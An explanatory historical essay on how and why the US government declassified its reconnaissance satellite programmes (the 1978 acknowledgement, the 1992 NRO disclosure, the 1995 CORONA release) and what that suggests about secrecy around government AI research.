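# The declassification of American satellite reconnaissance, commercial imagery, and what it suggests about secret AI research

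## What was secret about American reconnaissance satellites?

Reconnaissance satellites gather intelligence by photographing the ground or picking up radio and radar signals. The United States has flown them successfully since 1960, and since 1961 a single agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), has built and run them. The government classified even the agency's name until 18 September 1992, when the Department of Defense acknowledged that the NRO existed. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of the photographs from CORONA, the first satellites to bring back pictures of the Soviet Union. Commercial satellite imaging was growing in the same years.

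The American government kept several things about its reconnaissance satellites secret, and for more than one reason. People who doubt that governments can keep technical secrets often say this secrecy ended because private companies learned to take pictures from space, which made it pointless. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the government was hiding. The question matters for AI because private laboratories lead that field, and a government that classified its own AI research would have to reckon with outsiders catching up.

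### Film, resolution and radio links

CORONA, a program led by the CIA, used satellites that returned film to Earth. As a satellite passed over its targets, a camera exposed a long strip of film, which wound onto a reel inside a capsule. The capsule then separated, fell back through the atmosphere and came down under a parachute, which an aircraft tried to hook in mid-air. Analysts could not see the images until the capsule had been recovered and the film developed. According to Jeffrey Richelson, a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, eleven launches had failed by 1 May 1960 (Richelson 2000). The first success, in August 1960, lasted one day and yielded more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of flights by the U-2 spy plane, according to his later collection of documents, *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson 2007).

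Satellites carried a limited supply of film, and clouds wasted some of it, so the NRO developed its own weather satellites to find out which targets were clear. Film was also slow to reach the ground, and a crisis could be over before the capsule came down. An electro-optical satellite avoids both problems by recording its images electronically and sending them to the ground within minutes or hours. The Air Force had tried something similar in the 1950s with SAMOS, one version of which was meant to radio its pictures home. President Eisenhower approved CORONA in February 1958 because that work was delayed. A satellite that could do the job well, the KH-11 KENNEN, did not fly until late 1976. According to The Space Review, officials asked for such a system throughout the 1960s, sometimes just after a crisis such as the Six-Day War, but never clearly made it a priority.

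Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object an image can show, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. In a picture of an airfield at 10 metres, an analyst can make out the runways and big hangars, but a fighter aircraft 15 metres long covers only one or two dots and a car can't be seen. At 2 metres the fighter is seven or eight dots long, so the analyst can count the aircraft on the apron and tell large ones from small ones, but a car is a smudge two dots long. At 0.5 metres the fighter is thirty dots long, the shape of its wings is clear, and the analyst can usually tell a car from a lorry. These are rules of thumb, since haze and contrast also affect what an analyst can see. Comparisons between old film cameras and modern commercial ones are never exact, because engineers measure the resolution of film and the pixel size of digital sensors differently.

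The main American photographic systems differed a good deal on this measure. The figures for the film-return satellites come from *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012).

| System | Type | Years | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA (cameras KH-1 to KH-4B) | Film-return, wide area | 1959–1972 | 40 feet (12 m) at first, 6 feet (1.8 m) at the end |
| GAMBIT (KH-7) | Film-return, close look | 1963–1967 | 4 feet (1.2 m) at first, 2 feet (0.6 m) by 1966 |
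| GAMBIT (KH-8) | Film-return, close look | 1966–1984 | Sharper than the commercial satellites launched from 1998 |
| HEXAGON (KH-9 main camera) | Film-return, wide area | 1971–1984 | Sharper than the commercial satellites launched from 1998 |
| KH-11 | Electro-optical | From 1976, with successors still flying | No official figure |

CORONA photographed large areas, but its pictures were too coarse to show much of what analysts wanted to know about particular weapons and facilities. GAMBIT was built to take more detailed pictures, and HEXAGON replaced CORONA for searching large areas. Because secret satellites of the same age differed in how much detail they captured, a commercial camera could match one and still be far behind another.

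### How the secrecy began

SAMOS was not secret at first. Time's *All-Seeing Satellite*, published after a SAMOS satellite had reached orbit, recalled that an Air Force general, Homer Boushey, had explained its principles to a House committee in 1958. When Eisenhower reorganised the programme in August 1960, he ordered that it stay unclassified, apart from the details of its operation, its pictures and the work on sharper cameras. According to Richelson's *Out of the Black* (2008), the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 still listed the director of the SAMOS project. The CIA, by contrast, ran CORONA covertly from the start, behind a supposed scientific programme called DISCOVERER.

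Eisenhower's openness had limits. In September 1960 he told his science adviser that anyone could work out that the United States would want better pictures than SAMOS offered, but he still wanted the work on getting them kept "black", meaning wholly unacknowledged.

The government then abandoned its open policy over about eighteen months. According to an NRO chronology, the Air Force limited publicity on 17 January 1961, three days before Kennedy took office. It could announce that a SAMOS satellite had launched and reached orbit, but not whether the satellite worked. Later that month the Pentagon's head of public affairs described to Kennedy a "severe reduction" in what the press would learn. By the autumn the Pentagon had stopped acknowledging SAMOS launches, and in September 1961 the Defense Department and the CIA set up the NRO as a covert organisation. A directive of March 1962 classified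 the details of every military space programme, including those unrelated to reconnaissance, because hiding only the spy satellites would have drawn attention to them.

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and Eisenhower had to stop the flights over Soviet territory. Kennedy and his advisers did not want to acknowledge the satellites because they feared that Soviet leaders would then feel compelled to shoot them down too. A formal American intelligence estimate had similarly concluded in August 1960 that acknowledgement would force a Soviet reaction. On this view, Moscow could tolerate the satellites unless a public American statement turned them into a challenge.

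Richard Leghorn, whose company Itek built the CORONA camera, argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, the "worst possible" setting in which to defend them politically. Richelson's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* reports that some of Kennedy's advisers similarly warned that the Soviets could more easily portray a covert programme as illicit, but he rejected their advice.

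The issue came back in 1962, when disarmament talks and negotiations on the peaceful uses of space raised the question of whether reconnaissance from orbit was legitimate. By then the Soviets had protested privately several times. Kennedy ordered a review in May, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), and a committee reported at the start of July. Its members agreed on seventeen recommendations, including keeping tight security around the programme. They could not agree on two others, as Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the president in a covering note reproduced in CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019). According to an internal NRO history, Kennedy's aims for the policy included keeping the United States free to fly its satellites and preventing both political or physical interference with them and accidental or forced disclosure of how they worked and what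 they produced.

The original reason for the secrecy was diplomatic as well as technical. A country that knows when a satellite will pass, and how small an object it can see, knows what to cover up and when. But officials also considered telling the Soviets more. In November 1961 someone at the State Department proposed showing Soviet officials a sample of CORONA's work. The CIA's security staff predicted that this would do "grievous damage". Richelson calls their reasoning circular, because the only support they offered was a list of the steps the agency had already taken to keep the secret. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser commissioned a study of disclosing the American capability to the Soviets.

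A company that sells sharp satellite pictures weakens the technical reason for secrecy, but it does not directly reduce the fear that an official admission will provoke a foreign government. That fear could fade or persist regardless of what companies sell.

### The layers

Officials protected different pieces of information about satellite reconnaissance under different rules and later released them at different times.

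The most general secret was the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. Officials used "fact of" to mean the existence of an activity or organisation. *Time* wrote as early as 1961 that the secrecy around SAMOS "seemed academic". In 1966 a State Department representative argued that giving such a familiar fact so much special protection was damaging the integrity of the classification system. The interagency committee on reconnaissance, except for the State Department's member, wanted to keep that protection. The fact stayed classified until President Carter acknowledged it on 1 October 1978.

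Carter's statement did not cover the existence of the NRO. A 1963 memo lists the agency's title as classified Secret and the existence of the programme it managed as Top Secret. The *New York Times* mentioned the office briefly in 1971, and the *Washington Post* published a long article about it in 1973. For almost nineteen years after that, its existence was an open secret, widely discussed but still officially classified.

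The NRO did not begin to acknowledge that a given rocket was carrying one of its satellites until December 1996. It reasoned that outsiders could already tell from the launch site, the classified label and the orbit, which amateur observers could often determine. Secrecy about launches therefore cost money, achieved nothing and weakened respect for the rules. The popular account fits this layer of secrecy best, although the outsiders were hobbyists watching the sky and had not matched any secret technology.

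Each satellite programme had a secret codeword for a name, such as CORONA. A control system called BYEMAN, set up in 1961, protected technical, operational and management information about the satellites. The pictures came under a different system, TALENT-KEYHOLE, which Eisenhower had established in August 1960. Clearance for one did not include clearance for the other. In January 1962 the senior defence representative at the government's photographic interpretation centre complained that interpreters elsewhere, including those at Strategic Air Command, could not learn about a new CORONA camera whose pictures they would soon have to read.

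The same division still affected releases decades later. In September 2011 the NRO published long histories of GAMBIT and HEXAGON with most of the photographs blacked out, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency controlled the imagery. Versions with many pictures appeared only in December.

The government most closely protected the capability of its current satellites and its choice of targets. A picture can reveal both. When President Trump released a detailed photograph of an Iranian launch site in August 2019, satellite watchers quickly identified the spacecraft that had taken it, a probable descendant of the KH-11. Targets can remain sensitive even in old pictures. When the government released the KH-7 pictures in 2002, it held back those of Israel.

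Officials saw early on that they could give up one layer of secrecy to protect another. In May 1967 somebody, probably at the CIA, proposed that the United States admit to photographing the ground at a resolution of 3 to 10 feet, while implying that it needed nothing better. NASA and other civilian users could then have had the pictures, and the sharper systems would have been easier to keep secret. The government did not adopt the plan, but the proposal shows that releasing information does not always weaken secrecy.

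### The legal test

Presidents, not Congress, write nearly all American rules on classification. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* pointed out in September 2026. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, cited it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

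Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are all met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information must stay unclassified.

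Declassification is an authorised change of status, and officials must make it as soon as information no longer meets the standard for classification. In exceptional cases they may also release information that still meets the standard, if the public interest outweighs the damage. Historically valuable records lose their protection automatically after 25 years, with exemptions that include intelligence methods in use, available for use or under development. Applying the standard strictly can lead to declassification without any commercial pressure. In 2009 a member of the public requested records on QUILL, a radar satellite that had flown once, in 1964. The NRO found that it could not release the records while they were classified, but that it had no lawful basis for keeping them classified. It declassified the programme in 2012.

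Under one clause, classified information does not automatically become unclassified when somebody discloses "identical or similar information" without authority, so the newspaper articles of the 1970s would not have changed what was classified.

The clause on unauthorised disclosure doesn't cover commercial photographs, because a company that sells pictures from its own camera has not leaked anything. But commercial photographs do bear on the fourth condition, which concerns damage. If anyone can buy an equally sharp picture of the same place, an official will struggle to describe the harm in releasing an old one. The official still has to make that judgement, and may find other harm in the choice of target or in relations with the country pictured. The order came too late to govern the decisions of 1992 and 1995, which fell under earlier orders, but it would govern a classified AI programme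 today.

### Three versions of the claim

The statement that private capability ended the secrecy can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Officials may have released the secrets because they saw that companies had caught up and concluded that the secrets were worthless. If so, the releases should follow soon after the commercial match, the date from which anyone could buy images as sharp as those of a given secret system, and officials should have given this reason in their internal papers.

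A more modest version is that private capability removed an objection to release. Somebody wanted the release for other reasons, such as a scientist who needed old photographs or an agency tired of paying for security, and officials who would once have refused could no longer argue convincingly that it would do damage. In that case, the timing would depend on whoever was pushing for release, and commercial imagery would appear in the papers mainly as a reply to doubters.

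Alternatively, the commercial market may have set the limit on what could be released. Pictures sharper than any on sale would then stay classified, no matter how old they were or who asked for them. There is some support for this. In 1997, when the NRO's director, Keith Hall, proposed releasing the GAMBIT and HEXAGON photographs, a main obstacle was that the KH-8 and KH-9 pictures were better than those the new commercial satellites could take.

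What we should expect of secret AI research depends on which version is right. If outsiders catching up triggers release, secrecy lasts about as long as they take to match a capability after one developer reaches it. If the market only sets a limit, a government could release its older work year after year and keep its newest work secret indefinitely.

None of the versions can cover every layer of secrecy. A company can match a photograph, and by building a similar camera it can make some programme data less sensitive, but it has no equivalent of an agency's name. If private satellites influenced the acknowledgement of the NRO in 1992, it must have been for some reason other than their resolution.

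## Why was the National Reconnaissance Office acknowledged only in 1992?

Officials considered acknowledging the NRO several times in the twenty years before they did so. Its name was already poorly concealed, and those who refused worried mostly about what would follow an admission.

### The first attempts

The *New York Times* mentioned the NRO in 1971, but so briefly that no other journalist followed it up. The *Washington Post* article of December 1973 came about because somebody in Congress had accidentally disclosed the office's name in a published report. By January 1974 the CIA's security staff had counted eight references to the NRO in the press, according to declassified files that Richelson collected.

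After the *Post* article, the Pentagon's press office could confirm, if a reporter asked, that the NRO existed and that a senior Air Force civilian ran it, but nothing else. Officials did not regard this as declassification, and for several years the people who worked at the NRO still had to treat its existence as a secret.

John McLucas, who directed the NRO in the early 1970s, had talked to Richard Helms about formally acknowledging the office. As Director of Central Intelligence, Helms ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. McLucas recalled in 1996 that Helms feared a "slippery slope", in which a harmless first disclosure would lead to damaging ones. Even if Helms accepted that everybody knew about the NRO from newspaper articles, he could still worry that once officials confirmed its existence, they would have no obvious place to stop when someone asked what it cost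 or what it flew.

Other officials still prepared for the NRO's existence to be acknowledged. In about the summer of 1973 they drafted a directive on the NRO, with a passage to insert if they decided to make the agency public. They also planned a press release but had shelved it by February 1974. A working group then wrote more than seventeen pages on how much secrecy the programme needed, and the heads of the intelligence agencies met on 11 July to discuss the NRO's security.

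William Colby, by then Director of Central Intelligence, wanted to go further than releasing a name. According to an NRO (1974) memo, he opened the July meeting by stating his "strong desire" to declassify the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, and acknowledged strong feelings on both sides. In August he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that when officials were asked in public how the United States would check Soviet compliance with an arms agreement, they had to break the existing secrecy rule or appear evasive. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, replied to Colby the next day that the country had little to gain from the change and much to lose, and the rule stayed in place.

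### Carter admits to the satellites

Colby took his example from arms control because secrecy caused the most trouble there. In May 1972 President Nixon had signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited Soviet and American nuclear missiles. Members of Congress wanted to know how the government would catch the Soviets cheating. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird recommended telling Congress about the satellites, because people already knew about them and admitting they existed would make the government's assurances believable. Kissinger's aides advised against it, and he agreed with them.

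Some of the original reasons for silence had weakened by then. Richelson notes that the Soviet Union stopped protesting loudly about "space espionage" once it was flying its own reconnaissance satellites. Yet officials reconsidered the rule in 1974, 1976 and 1977 and kept it each time. In August 1977 Hans Mark, the NRO's director, told senior colleagues he expected the pressure to do something openly to be "too strong to resist".

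In May 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed declassifying the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance to help make the public case for a second SALT treaty. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, was willing but wanted to do it quietly. In June he told the Secretary of Defense that officials should wait some months, until a run of leaks had passed, and then start talking about the satellites casually when somebody asked.

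For a meeting on 13 September, Turner's staff set out the arguments for and against release in the Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification of the "fact of" US Satellite* (1978). In favour, they noted that government spokesmen might make a better case for the treaty, that agencies could use some high-resolution pictures for unclassified work, and that the government would gain credibility by admitting what people already knew.

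The list of arguments against an admission was longer. The staff called the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance the "first line of defense for security", and expected an admission to bring a series of further inquiries, particularly under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Soviets might react badly, as might developing countries on the United Nations committee on outer space. The admission might also do little for the treaty unless the government released pictures with it. Finally, it was an "irreversible step" that could prove harmful if the world changed. The staff did not include commercial satellites among the arguments for or against.

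The staff advised Turner to support a delay until mid-October so that officials could sound out Congress and foreign governments. That would put the announcement close to the trial of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold the manual for the KH-11 satellite to Soviet intelligence. The trial was due to start on 30 October. It might force the government to admit to the satellites in court, and the government would then lose some of the benefit of volunteering the fact. Turner worried instead that an announcement just before the trial would damage the prosecution, but the Justice Department did not share his concern.

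Carter approved the declassification on 21 September and announced it on 1 October in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. The State Department reviewed the reactions two weeks later and found that the harm some officials had feared had not occurred. An official on the National Security Council staff called the result "very good" compared with what the opponents had forecast. But a memo to Turner in November observed that, as his agency had predicted, the admission had not calmed public doubts about the treaty.

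From 1978 on, officials knew that they could acknowledge American spy satellites without provoking a serious foreign reaction. Commercial imagery had played no part in showing this. They still did not acknowledge the NRO for another fourteen years.

### A name that failed the test

Before the speech, the NRO told its staff in a memo of 28 September 1978, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance*, that the agency was "still not officially admissible" and that they could not discuss its work outside the existing secret channels. The CIA's *Public Acknowledgement of the 'Fact of' Photoreconnaissance Satellites* noted that staff would need help with the "paradox" that the government had declassified the existence of the satellites but was still classifying a wide range of facts about them.

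Turner came close to declassifying the NRO's name. In 1979 he planned to replace BYEMAN, TALENT-KEYHOLE and other codeword systems with a single system called APEX. The memos for the plan proposed declassifying the terms "National Reconnaissance Office" and "National Reconnaissance Program" because they "fail to meet the test of classification". That October he discussed the NRO with Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, and then tried to get the intelligence agencies to study the question, but they moved slowly. According to a memo that Richelson published, a security official complained in November that somebody at the NRO was supposed to be helping "but in truth is just stalling".

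Turner's finding was a legal one. He had the authority to protect intelligence secrets, but his staff had concluded that this secret did not qualify for protection. It stayed secret because Turner had tied its release to a much larger reform, which the Carter administration did not complete and the Reagan administration did not take up. In a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article, long after leaving office, Turner still had to call the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency". He explained in a footnote that its true name was classified "for reasons that are difficult to comprehend".

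An attempt to reopen the question in 1980 seems to have led to more secrecy. Abraham Wagner, who ran a small research firm in California, had just finished a Pentagon study of what the public could learn about American satellites from open sources. He sent the NRO a "devil's advocate" paper with four options for declassifying the agency. It reached Donald Haas, the deputy director, in July, with a covering note whose author found none of the arguments persuasive and expected Haas to find the paper useful mainly for blocking release. Haas apparently circled a sentence on the first page saying that the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed. The press office then stopped confirming it. Richelson suggests that the two events were connected but doesn't claim to have proved it.

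On 1 March 1981 the *New York Times* reported that the Reagan administration was considering declassifying the NRO. Major Richard McCormick, a Pentagon staff officer, suspected the newspaper of "baiting" the government into releasing material for its reporters. The administration did not declassify the NRO, but in 1987 it declassified the fact that American satellites could deliver pictures in near-real time. Officials could then acknowledge one of the programme's most important technical advances, though they still could not name the agency responsible for it.

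### April to September 1992

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Congress began looking for savings in defence and intelligence. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), the agency's official history of its relations with Congress, describes how the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to re-examine intelligence spending now that the country's main adversary had gone. The armed forces were also shrinking, which made them rely more on satellites. In 1992 members of both houses introduced bills to reorganise the intelligence agencies.

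In March Robert Gates, the new Director of Central Intelligence, asked Robert Fuhrman, a former senior executive at the aerospace company Lockheed, to lead a task force on the NRO. The task force was to advise Gates on the agency's future, including the issues that the two bills raised, according to the extract quoted by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified records. It examined how the NRO organised itself, where it put its offices and what part it should play in building and running satellites. Its report, finished in April, also recommended declassifying the "fact of" the NRO.

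Officials had heard that recommendation before, but this time they acted on it almost at once. On 1 May the NRO's board of directors gave guidance on moving from a covert to an overt organisation, including how to describe its mission in public and which officials to name. By the end of the month the staff had reduced the problem to four "big issues", which were how to keep what was good about the NRO, how much of its structure to reveal, how far to relax the codeword rules for military users, and how to handle the Freedom of Information Act. The agency's security staff apparently thought the NRO should stay covert.

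The NRO also asked for advice on the foreign consequences, and Richard Curl, who headed an office in the State Department's intelligence bureau, gave his recommendation in July. On 30 July Martin Faga, the NRO's director, sent his proposals to Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and to Gates. He cited the Fuhrman panel and the Senate Intelligence Committee, which also wanted the NRO declassified, and attached a paper on the implications in ten areas. Cheney and Gates eventually accepted five of his seven recommendations. The two they rejected mainly concerned satellites that intercept radio and radar signals.

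Faga put his case to both men in person on 2 September. The next day Gates told Cheney that some of the information about the NRO no longer needed protection, and on 15 September he sent the final list in a memo, *Declassification of Specified Information Relating to the National Reconnaissance Office* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1992). He cited his powers under the National Security Act of 1947 and the executive order on classification then in force, and stated that, in his judgement, disclosure would not damage national security. The memo, a little over a page long, gives no reasons for that judgement. The acting Secretary of Defense signed the declassification on 17 September, and his department announced it the next day.

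### What the Pentagon released

The Department of Defense's one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) confirmed that the NRO existed and was an agency of the department, funded through the National Reconnaissance Program. It described the NRO's mission as developing, buying and operating satellites and aircraft to collect intelligence around the world. It also set out how the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence divided responsibility for the agency, and gave a postal address and telephone number.

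Three officials were named: Faga, his deputy Jimmie Hill, and Rear Admiral Daniel March, the deputy director for military support. March's post was recent, and the NRO later listed it among the changes that followed the Fuhrman study and an earlier review. His inclusion suggests that the agency expected to deal more openly with the military.

The department added that it had declassified nothing else. During the summer officials had considered releasing the NRO's organisational structure, the names of its directorate heads and the existence of its signals intelligence satellites, but they kept all of this secret, along with the budget and the names of current satellite programmes. Other NRO employees still had to say that they worked for the Air Force, the Navy or whichever organisation had sent them. Some were advised which entrances to use so that journalists would not see them.

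The NRO also tried to protect itself against the questions an admission would bring. David Addington, the Defense Department's general counsel, drafted a letter to the Speaker of the House asking for a National Reconnaissance Office Security Act. The act would have exempted the agency from laws, including the Freedom of Information Act, that might force it to reveal its organisation, functions or files on intelligence collection. Nobody introduced the bill, but the NRO later obtained a narrower exemption from having to search its operational files in response to requests.

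Officials had found a partial answer to Helms's fear that one disclosure would force others. They could decide in advance where to stop and ask Congress to put that limit into law. The limit did change over time. The government acknowledged signals intelligence satellites in 1996, and the NRO later released information about its structure, its launches and its older satellites. Helms was right that more disclosures would follow the first, but officials chose them one at a time, so they are poor evidence that the first one did damage.

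### Why Faga wanted it

Faga explained his motives to the historian Gerald Haines in the NRO's *Mr Martin Faga Interviewed by Gerald Haines* (1996). He had worked at the CIA and the NRO in the 1970s and then spent twelve years on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, where Cheney was a member. By the time he became the NRO's director in 1989, he already believed that the government should publicly acknowledge the office.

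Faga's main reason was that the armed forces had become important users of the satellites. The satellites could now deliver information in nearly real time, so commanders could use it during a battle. Most of those forces worked at the ordinary Secret level, without the special clearances that satellite intelligence required. Faga thought they needed to know what the NRO was and roughly what its satellites did, and to practise with them in exercises before a war. None of that was practical while the agency's existence was itself restricted. When Haines asked whether the Gulf War of 1991 had prompted his view, Faga replied that he had held it since before he arrived.

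He also thought the pretence was bad for security. He told Cheney that the NRO's existence was "classified, but it's not secret", and called the situation "corrosive". In Congress and later as director, he had found it hard to get people to take the agency's real security needs seriously when everybody discussed its most basic secret. He gave Cheney the example of his son, who had joined the Navy in 1991. After a newspaper in Faga's home town published an accurate article about Faga's job, NRO security officers briefed the son on how to deal with questions. The son told his father that evening that the briefing had gone fine, except that he "never could figure out what the secret was".

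The secrecy also complicated the NRO's plan to bring its scattered staff together in a million-square-foot headquarters at Chantilly, Virginia. Laurie recounts that the aerospace company Rockwell began the construction in 1991 to disguise who would be moving in. The cost of the building caused a row in the Senate in 1994, and some people at the NRO blamed the declassification for exposing the agency to it. Faga thought the row would probably have happened anyway, because members of Congress had talked freely about the NRO even when they were not supposed to.

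People outside the government saw other motives. In the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Spy-in-the-Sky Agency Disclosed*, published the day after the announcement, experts linked the disclosure to the agency's budget, which Congress had just cut for the first time. Officials feared further cuts if nobody could defend the NRO by name at an open hearing. Richelson told the newspaper that the Bush administration had promised civilian scientists more satellite pictures, and that it was awkward to share them while denying that the agency behind them existed. Both explanations are plausible, though Faga, who talked to Haines at length about shrinking budgets, did not offer them as a reason for the declassification.

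### Cheney's objection and the commercial satellites

Gates was willing to declassify the NRO, but Cheney took longer to persuade. Cheney objected that once you release something "you can never back out", so a wrong decision creates a problem you cannot undo. Faga remembered this as a legitimate concern that Cheney applied to many other matters too. Turner's staff had raised the same concern in 1978.

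The *Washington Post* had reported the NRO's existence nineteen years earlier. Faga explained the continued worry about losing the secret by comparing the NRO to a covert operation such as the American one in Afghanistan, which was hardly covert after a while. The government could still officially deny it, and an acknowledgment would end that denial for good. The denial was useful only if an open admission would cause trouble abroad, so Cheney's objection depended on what Faga called the main remaining concern, that other countries might object to American reconnaissance if the United States admitted to it.

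Faga also took that concern seriously, but he thought it had weakened because so much reconnaissance, or activity like it, was already going on. Haines asked, "Even in the commercial world?" Faga agreed, saying that some of the commercial work was for studying natural resources but still produced images of reconnaissance quality. He added that many countries were doing such work and that other governments seemed to accept it reasonably well.

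This is the only mention of commercial imaging in the record of the decision, and it supports much less than the popular account claims. Faga said that photographing other countries from space had become normal, and he credited foreign governments' programmes at least as much as private firms. He did not say that a company had matched the NRO's cameras or made it pointless to hide the NRO's existence. The historian raised the commercial part, and Faga was recalling events from four years earlier. Richelson attributes the decision to the wider use of the NRO's products inside government, pressure from the Senate committee, the Fuhrman panel and Faga's view that the name failed the legal test. He does not include commercial satellites in that list or mention them when he describes the internal papers from 1992. The government has blacked out what the other officials said on 2 September, so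 one of them may have brought up commercial satellites.

Faga wanted the NRO acknowledged before he became director, for reasons to do with soldiers and security rules, so officials did not release the secret because private companies had caught up. His account does fit the weaker claim that private capability removed an objection to a release somebody already wanted, but commercial imaging was only a small part of what removed it. Carter's announcement had already shown that other governments would tolerate an American admission. When Faga consulted Britain and Australia in 1992, both likewise encouraged him to go ahead, because they thought that they and the Americans would be better off. After the NRO was announced, a couple of foreign attachés mentioned it to him, and he knew of no other diplomatic effect.

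Signals intelligence satellites offer a comparison, because companies that sold satellite photographs did nothing to make eavesdropping from orbit seem normal. Officials were much more nervous about acknowledging these satellites than photographic ones. In 1978 Mark, the NRO director who was ready to acknowledge the photographic satellites, had suggested classifying the signals satellites more highly. According to Richelson, when the NRO proposed acknowledging them in 1995, the State Department's intelligence bureau appears to have worried about the reaction in Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted ground stations for them. This nervousness is consistent with Faga's argument that familiarity made an admission safer. But the Clinton administration acknowledged the signals satellites in September 1996, only four years after the NRO's existence was acknowledged, although commercial imaging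 had not made that admission easier.

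## Why were the CORONA photographs released in 1995?

The Pentagon acknowledged the NRO's existence in 1992 but released no satellite pictures. Officials had considered making CORONA public twenty years earlier, as an argument for arms control, but dropped the idea. By the time President Clinton released the photographs in 1995, the people pressing for them were mostly interested in the environment or Cold War history, and the officials who reviewed the pictures no longer thought they were worth keeping secret.

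### The release dropped in 1972

CORONA's last satellite flew in May 1972, the month Nixon signed the first SALT agreements. According to Richelson, officials then seriously considered declassifying the programme to show that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. The CIA made a film about CORONA's history, *A Point in Time*, which it could show the public if the release went ahead.

The release did not go ahead, and Richelson doesn't say why. One likely obstacle was that publishing CORONA's story meant admitting that the United States photographed other countries from orbit, which no president admitted until 1978.

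Helms, still head of the CIA, dedicated a museum display of CORONA equipment in 1972, but only people with security clearances could see it. The CIA's file on the making of the film, *A Point in Time* (1975), includes drafts of his speech, in which he explained that the display "must for the present remain classified" and hoped that it could move to the Smithsonian Institution as the world came to accept satellite reconnaissance. The film had a similarly small audience. General Electric, Itek, Eastman Kodak and Lockheed, which had helped with it, passed a print from one to the next. Each could keep it for up to a week and show it to employees with the right clearance.

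The Smithsonian asked for the CORONA camera in 1973, 1976, the early 1980s and 1990. Successive Directors of Central Intelligence refused every request, saying that the camera would reveal intelligence methods and that national space policy did not allow its release. Robert McDonald, an NRO officer who worked on the eventual release, recounts these attempts in his April 1995 article, *Opening the Cold War Sky to the Public*.

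Scientists wanted the pictures too. In 1978 Frank Press, the president's science adviser, persuaded Carter to have the CIA set up a task force on declassifying them. The agency decided the time was not right and released nothing, according to *The MEDEA Program*, Baker and Zall's history of the later, more successful attempt, in which both took part.

### Gore and the scientists

Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, reopened the question in 1990 by asking the CIA and the NRO to consider whether they could release environmental information from their classified data without harming national security. That year he and Senator Sam Nunn also introduced a bill to move substantial defence and intelligence resources into work on ecological problems.

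Gates replied in January 1992 that intelligence could perhaps "play a greater role in the future". The CIA was interested because the Cold War was ending and the agency was looking for new work. Gates asked Linda Zall, a CIA officer, to find out what the secret satellites could offer earth science. She wrote a highly classified report on the question and met a good deal of resistance inside the intelligence agencies, as The Irish Times' *The spy who loved the planet* describes.

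Later that year the CIA set up an Environmental Task Force of about 70 scientists, with Zall in charge. The agency gave each of them a high-level clearance so that they could learn how the satellites worked and look through the archives. Gore became vice president in January 1993, and by the end of the year he had arranged for the group to become permanent, under the name MEDEA.

The scientists found that spy satellites had mostly photographed intelligence targets. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed pictures of the oceans. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new images of sea ice, glaciers, forests and deserts. At first, only the cleared scientists could examine them.

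The CORONA film was useful for this work because each frame covered roughly 10 miles by 120, so a photograph of a missile site also showed much of the surrounding country. NASA's civilian Landsat satellites began taking pictures in 1972, the year CORONA stopped, so releasing the CORONA archive would also extend scientists' satellite record back to 1960.

### Was it safe to release them?

The environmental scientists could judge whether the pictures were useful, but a second group, the Classification Review Task Force, had to decide whether releasing them would do harm. The fullest account of what followed is *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (1996) by Kevin Ruffner, a CIA historian who edited the first volume of CORONA documents. Ruffner writes that Gates formed the task force shortly after becoming Director of Central Intelligence, to examine whether satellite pictures could be released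 at all.

McDonald explains that the group also had a military purpose. After the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf had praised satellite pictures but complained that they were hard to get. The Central Imagery Office, formed in mid-1992, responded by reviewing the security rules, and it led the task force. The main aim was to remove the codeword controls that kept pictures from military users. The same review also considered whether to declassify the old archives for scientists and other outsiders. Faga had made much the same military argument for acknowledging the NRO.

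By early 1994 the task force had recommended releasing all the pictures from CORONA and two smaller programmes of the same period, ARGON and LANYARD. It concluded that releasing them posed no threat to national security. ARGON was a mapping satellite that took much coarser pictures than CORONA. LANYARD, which was meant to take sharper ones, flew a single, partly successful mission in 1963.

Other officials wondered how the United States should admit that it had photographed friendly as well as hostile countries for decades. Some worried that people would suspect domestic spying, because the satellites had photographed some American territory. Releasing the pictures would also reveal something about the cameras and spacecraft. According to Ruffner, the most troublesome question was whether the agencies could still protect information about later satellites from Freedom of Information Act requests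 once they had released the early pictures.

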